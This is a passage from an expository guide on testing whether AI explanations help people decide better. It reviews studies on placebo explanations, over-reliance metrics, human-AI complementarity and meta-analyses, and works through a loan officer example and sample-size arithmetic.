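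After learning the rules and notation and practising with feedback, participants got an average of 45% of their 30 answers right. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would average 50%. Participants did tend to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. This is the worse mistake in a safety check, because it means approving a robot that can still come to harm.

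Neither translating the symbols into English nor drawing them as a decision tree made a significant difference. Shorter specifications were no easier, at least within the range tested. The task may be hard in any notation because it requires people to imagine plans that obey every line and still fail.

People who knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses these logics, did somewhat better but were especially overconfident. Across all participants, confidence was nearly the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Only 13 people counted as familiar with the field, so the result for experts is tentative, but it is still a good reason not to let the most experienced person decide whether a specification is clear.

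*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) still describes temporal logic as interpretable, but it proposes a way for users to avoid the formulas. Users label examples of behaviour as acceptable or not, and answer questions in ordinary language when they can, while software narrows down the specification. Judging one example is probably easier than imagining all the plans that a formula permits. The paper's illustration uses a simulated user, so researchers also need to test whether people would choose the right labels.

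### Why people think they understand

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those whose heatmaps were only 55% correct, 37% (about 18 people) agreed, but only two people in that group could name the rule. Ratings were weakly to moderately related to accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly unrelated when they weren't.

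Psychologists call this kind of mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, after asking people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after having to write out how the devices worked. They had mistaken knowing what a device does and recognising its parts for knowing how it works.

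Explanations of AI can produce the same feeling. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding after reading explanations of individual outputs, then lowered the rating after a test. The officer who has read sixty attributions may feel he understands the software until someone asks him what score an applicant would get with one fewer missed payment.

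Familiar material may make the illusion worse. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict whether a simple program would classify sentences about restaurants as positive or negative. Some versions of the program were partly random. People predicted these versions less accurately but didn't rate them as less predictable. In another study, which used coloured shapes and meaningless labels, people's ratings did reflect how predictable the system was. The researchers suggest that people who can judge a sentence themselves mistake that ability for knowledge of the program.

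People who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable than people who saw bar charts of the same numbers, but they were no better at predicting what it would do.

### Explanations with nothing in them

People can also give high ratings to an explanation that contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. Saying "because I have to make copies" gives no reason, since everyone in the queue has to make copies. People still accepted this excuse about as readily as a real one when the favour was small, but not when it was large. Langer called such information placebic.

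In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations in a software prototype that recommended healthy food. The placebos raised people's trust in the prototype about as much as real explanations did. The study was small, and trust is only one kind of rating. Two later experiments also tested what people had learned.

In Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, people practised chess puzzles with an AI that recommended moves, then solved new puzzles alone. One group saw placebo explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the recommendation already implied. A second group saw actionable explanations, which people could use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A third group saw only the moves.

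On the new puzzles, people who had received actionable explanations did significantly better than the placebo group, but not significantly better than the group without explanations. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly among the three groups. The researchers discarded 44% of the test attempts because people had left them unfinished, taken more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. This may have removed careless participants, but also people who hadn't understood, so the performance results are uncertain.

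The other experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction*, used a more practical task. It asked 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary Americans to start claiming their state pensions. After each practice problem, everyone saw the right answer, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation. One group got placebo explanations, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The other got actionable explanations, such as that this person would live long and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments.

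| Average error in years (63 people per group) | No explanation | Placebo | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test, without explanations | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Actionable explanations again beat placebos on the test. Their advantage over no explanation was significant for the bonuses people earned for accuracy, but not for the error itself. The placebo group performed about as well as the group that got no explanation.

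Satisfaction with the AI was equivalent in the two groups that had received explanations; the researchers could rule out a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. A survey would therefore not have shown that one group had learned more. But two of the three satisfaction statements were about enjoying the AI, and it isn't surprising that people enjoyed both versions equally. Ratings of whether the explanations had helped were higher for the actionable version, though not significantly. A better questionnaire or a larger sample might have detected the difference.

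The researchers had also expected placebo explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation. Neither experiment found that, so we shouldn't assume that just any explanation will satisfy users. People may be harder to satisfy when they are trying to learn something than when they are waiting for a photocopier.

Both experiments tested whether people had learned chess tactics or pension rules, which isn't quite the same as understanding an AI. The AI's recommended answers were correct, so participants who learned the task also learned to predict the AI. If the AI made mistakes, getting better at the task could make them worse at predicting it.

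### What satisfaction scales are good for

Ratings are still the obvious way to find out whether people find a screen confusing or tiresome, and officers who dislike an explanation may stop opening it. Schuff and colleagues cite research on university teaching in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less. A university would need to measure both, because measuring only learning would miss the students' discouragement, and measuring only how much they felt they had learned would lead it back to lectures.

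The wording of the questions matters. Schuff and colleagues started with 60 statements about how predictable a system seems, had experts and members of the public criticise them, and kept six after a study with 200 people. One of the six is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." This is much closer to something we can test than "I enjoyed the AI agent."

But even a well-made scale measures a feeling. Among the people who predicted the restaurant program, ratings on the new scale had almost no simple correlation with accuracy (r = .05). A modest relationship appeared only after the researchers took trust and several other factors into account. In the same analysis, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately.

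The most useful comparison may be between a person's rating and their test score. The lender could ask each officer before the test how many of the 20 outputs they expect to predict correctly, and afterwards how many they think they got right. An officer who scores 11 but thinks he scored 18 needs help more urgently than one who knows he scored 11, because the overconfident officer is less likely to ask a colleague before confirming a refusal.

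## Test whether people decide better

An officer can pass every test of understanding and still make bad decisions. Suppose he predicts all 20 outputs correctly in a forward simulation test. He knows the software will refuse an applicant who earns 30 thousand and has missed two payments, so the refusal doesn't surprise him and he doesn't look for the bank's letter. The lender therefore also has to test his decisions, by giving him files that include some wrong refusals and counting how many files he decides correctly.

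### Predicting the AI and using its advice

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran both kinds of test with the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four other meals that it had classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

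In the first experiment, 183 people saw a meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision people would really make. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw the answer with an explanation, which was of one type for half of the meals and the other type for the rest.

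| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

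The explanations tied on the prediction test, so it did not show the 15-point difference in how people handled the AI's mistakes. Ratings were no better a guide, because the people who judged the meals trusted and preferred the list of ingredients but caught fewer mistakes with it.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can judge a meal without reading the explanation. People in the prediction task found the ingredient explanations more demanding. Those judging meals may have skipped that effort and accepted the AI's answer, and may even have taken a demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

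The experiments are weaker evidence that a proxy task leads designers to the wrong choice. A designer who followed the ratings from the prediction task would have chosen the similar meals, which were the better display when the AI was wrong. That may have been luck, but it means the proxy ratings were wrong about people's later preferences, not about their performance. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

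They also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction task had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. If the lender wants to know how officers normally decide, it shouldn't ask them to talk through the files during the test.

Trust has a similar weakness as a measure, because it reflects whether people follow the AI more than whether they should. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often (r = .425). But reported reliance tended to be lower among people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions and higher among those who used the AI's explanations.

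Misleading explanations can raise trust too. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when the explanations hid its bias than when they revealed it.

### Count right and wrong answers separately

A test of whether people decide better needs at least two measures. The first, agreement with right answers, is the share of the AI's right answers that a person accepts. The second, error recovery, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one.

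Under-reliance is the share of the AI's right answers that a person rejects, so it is always 100% minus agreement. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts. With only two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so over-reliance is 100% minus recovery.

When a task has more than two options, people can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. In the cognitive-forcing experiment on replacing ingredients, people followed 48% of the wrong suggestions and corrected 27%. In the other 25% of cases, they rejected the AI's suggestion but still got the answer wrong. Reporting only over-reliance would make the participants look more successful than they were.

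### Count the changes of mind

High agreement with the AI doesn't prove that it helped, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. Raees and Papangelis's review describes two measures that Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed to deal with this. The person decides first, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. The measures use only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

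Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which a person switches to the right answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the lender gives an officer 100 test files. He decides whether each applicant should get a loan, then sees the software's decision and can change his mind.

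| Officer's first decision | Software's decision | Files | Officer right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| All files | | 100 | 73 |

He accepts 65 of the software's 70 right answers (93%), but he had already reached 50 of them by himself. His RAIR is 15 out of 20 (75%), and his RSR is 8 out of 20 (40%). He often gives up a correct decision to follow the software's wrong answer. If he had always known when to follow the software, he would have got 90 files right instead of 73.

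An explanation can improve one of these measures while worsening the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to switch, whether or not switching was a good idea. The size of both effects is uncertain, with intervals of 0.3 to 32.9% for RAIR and 1.0 to 24.6% for RSR.

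The relative measures have two drawbacks for our lender. First, they require the officer to decide before he sees the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, so the results may not apply to a screen that shows the software's answer at once. Second, they leave out the bottom row of the table. If the officer first agrees with a wrong refusal, then follows a page number on the screen to the bank's letter and overturns it, neither RAIR nor RSR counts his success, even though the lender bought the screen for exactly those cases.

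Researchers also calculate over-reliance in different ways. The officer ends up accepting 22 of the 30 wrong answers in the table, so his over-reliance is 73% by the definition above. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that instead divides the number of right first decisions he changed to wrong ones by the number of cases of initial disagreement. That gives 12 out of 40, or 30%, for the same files.

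Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not yet agreed on its measures. Ten of the 22 studies they reviewed took what they call the traditional view, which covers only the AI's advice and the final decision. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two measured how far the AI dominates people's decisions, for better or worse. Anyone comparing two studies should therefore check the formulas first. Researchers can make comparison easier by publishing a table like the one above, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

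### The better display depends on the AI's accuracy

If we know how often the AI is right, we can combine agreement and recovery into overall accuracy. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right:

accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery

In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students with written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who saw the AI's probabilities accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles, but we can use these rates to calculate how each group would do with a more accurate AI.

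| Share of AI answers that are right | Written explanations | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2 = 57.0% | 0.6 × 75.8 + 0.4 × 37.5 = 60.5% |
| 90% | 0.9 × 84.2 + 0.1 × 16.2 = 77.4% | 0.9 × 75.8 + 0.1 × 37.5 = 72.0% |

Written explanations score 8.4 points higher than probabilities when the AI is right and 21.3 points lower when it is wrong. They are therefore better overall only if p, the share of answers the AI gets right, is above roughly 72%. Probabilities are the better choice when the AI is right 60% of the time, and written explanations are better at 90%.

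An explanation can appear to improve decisions just by making people follow the AI more often. If the AI is usually right, people who follow it more will score higher, even if the explanation has made them worse at catching its mistakes.

The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same as the AI improves, which is unlikely. People who learn that an AI is nearly always right may stop checking it, so recovery would fall. The mistakes a better AI still makes may also be harder to spot. The differences between the two groups of students also weren't statistically significant, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic but aren't a sound basis for choosing which display to buy.

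Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If leaving one of the AI's errors in place costs three times as much as rejecting one of its right answers, the written explanations break even only when p reaches about 88%. A lender should decide what each kind of mistake costs before comparing the screens.

### Beating both the person and the AI

Even if a screen makes officers more accurate, the lender may make fewer mistakes without them. Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose an officer gets 85% of decisions right by himself, the software gets 95%, and the officer using the software gets 92%. The software has helped him, but they have not achieved complementary performance, because the software is more accurate alone.

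A person and an AI together do better than the AI alone when the person corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. This becomes difficult as the AI improves. Suppose 95 of every 100 refusals the software makes are right. An officer who overturns 95% of the wrong refusals and only 5% of the right ones would do no better than the software, because she would correct 4.75 refusals and spoil 4.75. An officer who meets the lender's specification, overturning 90% of the wrong refusals and 2% of the right ones, would get 97.6% of these cases right.

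Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier experiments had set a much easier test. Those experiments often found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but the AI was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have helped. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51.1% right, the AI got 87.0%, and people with the AI got 74.6%.

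The researchers chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, either to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer law-school admissions questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the admissions questions. Some people worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer, either alone, always with an explanation of its second answer, or with one only when the AI was unsure. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the admissions questions.

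Every group with AI support was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't significantly increase that advantage. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right. They got 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its top answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so people tended to be more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

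The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its top answer explained did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on it less. Participants could learn this because they found out after each review whether they had been right, but a loan officer who confirms a wrong refusal gets no such feedback.

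The comparison group in this experiment saw the AI's confidence scores as well as its answers. People can already use those scores to spot doubtful answers, so an explanation had to help them further to show a benefit. This is a sensible standard for designers because a confidence score takes little space and almost no time to read.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on subjects including science, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the test questions right, while the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. Sending some questions to people, based on how confident they and the AI were, raised accuracy only to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice of which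 questions to send to people would have had limited benefit.

The researchers also showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. Nobody saw the two answers without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to either gain.

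*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without written explanations. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one pair of conditions and 3.8 in the other. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement therefore doesn't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

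### What the pooled experiments found

Single experiments can mislead, so researchers also combine them in meta-analyses. These express results as standardised differences. A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores typically vary. If the standard deviation of officers' scores is 10 percentage points, a standardised gain of 0.5 equals 5 percentage points.

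Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose among fixed options. People who had an AI's answers and explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people who had only the AI's answers by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would add about one point, and most of the benefit would come from the AI's answers.

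Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment of people to groups or the removal of participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Studies | Gain over AI-only support |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

The gain in the low-risk studies was not statistically significant, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14. Leaving out only the high-risk studies gives an average of 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which covered nine articles, also found a small, non-significant gain over AI-only support.

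The average gains were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the gains differed between these forms of explanation by no more than we would expect from chance.

Haag's results also can't show how explanations produced their small gain, because he pooled overall accuracy, which depends on how often each study's AI was right. An explanation that only made people more compliant would raise accuracy in a study with a good AI and lower it in one with a bad AI. To distinguish better judgement from compliance, a meta-analysis would have to pool agreement and recovery separately, but many studies don't report them.

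*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to test whether people and AI perform better together than either does alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23.

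Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI, including language models, and almost none of the same studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results also allowed a comparison with the better of the person and the AI, and in those the combination did worse by 0.35. Better technology has therefore not made complementary performance the normal result, at least in the experiments published so far.

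In the update, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), which looks more encouraging than Haag's result. Haag's comparison with AI-only support is better evidence about explanations, because Vaccaro and colleagues were comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. The update also relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

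Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to do better by both standards when they divided the work, for example by doing different sub-tasks. This finding also comes from comparing different experiments, but it fits the lender's situation. The software is better at arithmetic, and only the officer can read the bank's letter. The lender could ask him to check the entries and let the software recalculate the score, instead of asking him to judge the whole decision again.

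### Whether the averages hide successes

Defenders of explanations can reply that an average over such different tasks is a poor guide to the effect in any one of them. Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in large mazes but not in small ones, so an average over all the mazes would have hidden the benefit. Haag himself argues that an explanation's effect depends on how well it suits the task.

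If explanations helped a lot on some tasks and did harm on others, the results should vary more than they would by chance. The I² statistic estimates the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain. It was 50% in Haag's 68 comparisons with AI-only support, so the comparisons were not all measuring an effect of the same size. This supports the idea that the effect depends on the task.

But much of that variation came from a few results. When Haag removed the five most unusual comparisons, I² fell to 15%, and the remaining variation was no longer statistically distinguishable from chance. The average gain rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. Removing five large successes would have lowered it, so some of the five were probably failures. Most of the other 63 comparisons are compatible with a small benefit of about the same size in each.

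Removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and chance variation in small studies can obscure real differences. Explanations may therefore help a great deal on some tasks, but the figures give much less support to the idea that such tasks are common among those researchers have tested.

Haag's comparison of explanation types also doesn't show whether people decide better when an explanation lets them check the AI's answer, because he sorted explanations into attributions, examples and counterfactuals. A heatmap that exposes an error and one that doesn't would both count as attributions. Someone could re-sort the explanations in Haag's 33 studies by whether people can verify the AI's answer from them, as Fok and Weld did with theirs.

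The reply is a good reason for the lender to test its own screen instead of giving up on explanations, but not a reason to expect success. Until the lender has evidence from its own task that its screen is an exception, it should expect an explanation to add little to the software's answer.

### From the test to the lender's files

The lender can now compare the table of entries and points with AI-only support. It assigns officers to one screen or the other and gives them the same refusals to review. In practice only 5% of refusals are wrong, so an officer would have to read 400 files to see 20 mistakes. To save time, the lender uses a test set in which half the refusals are wrong, but overall accuracy on this set doesn't mean the same thing as overall accuracy in real work.

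Suppose the officers produce these invented results. The lower rows apply their rates to the 1,200 refusals that one officer reviews in twenty mornings.

| | AI-only support | Table of entries and points |
|---|---|---|
| Right refusals confirmed (agreement) | 99% | 96% |
| Wrong refusals overturned (recovery) | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy in the test, with half the refusals wrong | 69.5% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy at work, with 5% wrong | 96.1% | 95.2% |
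| Wrong refusals overturned, out of 60 | 24 | 48 |
| Right refusals overturned, out of 1,140 | 11 | 46 |

Officers' accuracy in the test is 18.5 percentage points higher with the table of points, but the table would make them slightly less accurate at work. The rates of agreement and recovery are the same in both settings, but at work right refusals are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the drop in agreement matters more. If a report gave only the test accuracy, the lender would expect an improvement it wouldn't get.

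The table could still be the better choice despite its lower accuracy. With it, 24 more people in twenty mornings would get loans they were entitled to, but the lender would also make about 34 more loans that its rules forbid. Neither screen meets the specification. d′ is higher with the table (about 2.6 compared with 2.1), so the table seems to help officers tell right refusals from wrong ones. The lender could keep the table and require officers to cite the page that contradicts an entry before they overturn a refusal, which might prevent some of the forbidden loans.

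The lender should then test the new version on files with far fewer mistakes. Officers who find an error in every other file will probably look harder than officers who find one in twenty, so recovery could fall well below 80% once the screen is in daily use. The lender can check this by slipping a few files with known errors into each morning's work and counting how many the officers catch, provided it stops the letters for those files before they go out.

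## Plan the study: participants, comparisons and sample size

Now that the lender knows what to measure, it has to decide who takes part, what each group sees, how often the software will be wrong in the study, and how many officers it needs.

### Recruit people who do the job

Solving a maze takes no special training, so researchers who use mazes can recruit the public online. Loan officers have training and habits that can change how they use an explanation, for better or worse.

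In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians avoid being misled by a bad model. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. They read about patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

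Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
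| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

If crowd workers had made this mistake, we would have blamed their ignorance of anatomy. Clinicians know that pneumonia affects the lungs, so they must have overlooked the heatmap, misunderstood it, or trusted the prediction anyway. The study doesn't settle how much heatmaps can help. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have lowered accuracy slightly or restored more than half of what was lost.

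Developers can also misread explanations, even from tools made for them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which draws a separate curve for each input. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

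For one of the planted problems, the researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which created a spike in the chart at that age. Four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools because they were public and popular, a reason that crowd workers who had never heard of SHAP wouldn't have had.

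Expertise can also change which explanation works. In a 2024 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right on six. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the suspicious areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the disease for comparison.

| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
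| When the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI was right, the boxes helped radiologists only if the AI reported low confidence, and helped the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. Testing only one of these groups would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. Nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

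Professionals are hard to recruit, so researchers often have to choose between the right participants and a strong design. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The one it rated most rigorous had 118 participants, none of them experts.

Cheaper tests are still useful for discarding weak designs. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes one that needs no participants. Researchers train a model on exactly what a user would see, including the explanation, and check whether it can predict the right decision. If it can't, the screen may not contain enough information for a person either. But the model doesn't imitate human behaviour, so the test can't show whether officers would use the information.

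### Decide what each group sees

A full experiment has four conditions. The difference between any two neighbouring rows in this table isolates one ingredient:

| Condition | What comparing it with the row above isolates |
|---|---|
| No AI | – |
| AI-only support | The effect of the AI's answer |
| AI with a placebo explanation | The effect of having something extra to read |
| AI with the real explanation | The effect of what the explanation contains |

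A study that compares only the first and last rows mixes all three effects, which can make explanations look better than they are. Haag's pooled gain is 0.52 over no support but only 0.09 over AI-only support. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of five anaesthesiologists who predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen better with a system that included SHAP explanations than without the system. The physicians never used the system without the explanations, so the prediction alone may have produced the whole benefit.

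Amarasinghe and colleagues ran all four types of condition with professional fraud analysts. An online merchant's model scores each purchase for risk and automatically approves the safest and rejects the riskiest, and analysts review the rest. Three analysts reviewed 500 past purchases in each of seven conditions, approving each purchase, declining it, or escalating it to a senior colleague. The conditions included three real explanation methods and two placebos. One placebo listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed useless ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

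The researchers measured mistakes by their monetary cost. They set the cost of letting a fraud through at three times its value, and of blocking an honest purchase at 0.8 times its value. The time per decision includes ten minutes for each escalation.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost to mistakes | Seconds per decision | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 48.6% |
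| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 38.7% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56 | 38.7% |
| With useless inputs | 9.7% | 62 | 29.9% |

The score made analysts much faster. None of the real explanations significantly reduced the cost of mistakes, and taken together they slowed the analysts down. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

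The analysts' opinions were more favourable. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They rated the information much lower when they saw placebos, so they could recognise a poor explanation, but their decisions were no worse.

A study with crowd workers would have missed most of this. They have no senior colleague to consult and no routine for the explanations to interrupt. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for information only people in their job would think of, such as how the highlighted inputs related to their own past decisions.

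Researchers should also consider comparing explanations with help that doesn't explain the model. Chen and Talwalkar describe a test in which participants matched documents, as a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made worse decisions than those who saw only the model's score, though most thought the highlights were helpful. Highlighting similar passages in the two documents worked better than either.

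### Choose how often the AI is wrong

About 5% of the lender's refusals are wrong. An officer who reviews 20 typical files will see one wrong refusal on average, so his error recovery will usually be either 0 or 100%. If the lender draws the files at random, 36% of officers won't see any (0.95²⁰).

Making half the refusals wrong would give the lender more information from each officer, but it would also make the officers more watchful than they are at work, and they might start to distrust correct refusals.

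This choice may have affected the fraud analysts' results. In an earlier experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the same three analysts reviewed purchases from the same merchant, but the researchers had arranged for half the purchases to be fraudulent. The analysts became much less accurate when they saw the model's score, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the true rate of 15% and found no such benefit. But they also let the analysts escalate cases, used more purchases and measured mistakes in money, so we can't be sure that the fraud rate made the difference.

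In Amarasinghe and colleagues' study, money was a better measure than accuracy, because an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time. Accuracy in the study's seven conditions ranged from only 77 to 83%.

Some studies avoid the problem by including only cases where the AI's advice is correct, so a participant who always followed it would get a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did this to keep the study short and lists it as a limitation.

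The explanation can also be right or wrong independently of the answer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations in a clinical setting, found that explanations full of mistakes hurt people's performance when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. If the lender uses a language model to write explanations, its test files should include all four combinations of right and wrong answers with right and wrong explanations.

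The best solution is to keep the real error rate and give each person more cases. At 5%, an officer who reviews 120 files over two mornings will see six wrong refusals. If that takes too long, the lender can raise the rate moderately, tell nobody what it is, and later check the result by planting a few errors in daily work.

### Work out how many people are needed

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that the study has to detect. For two equal groups, the usual approximation is:

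n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised difference between the groups. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no true difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it will detect a true difference of size d four times out of five. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages.

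| Standardised difference (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.09 | about 1,940 |

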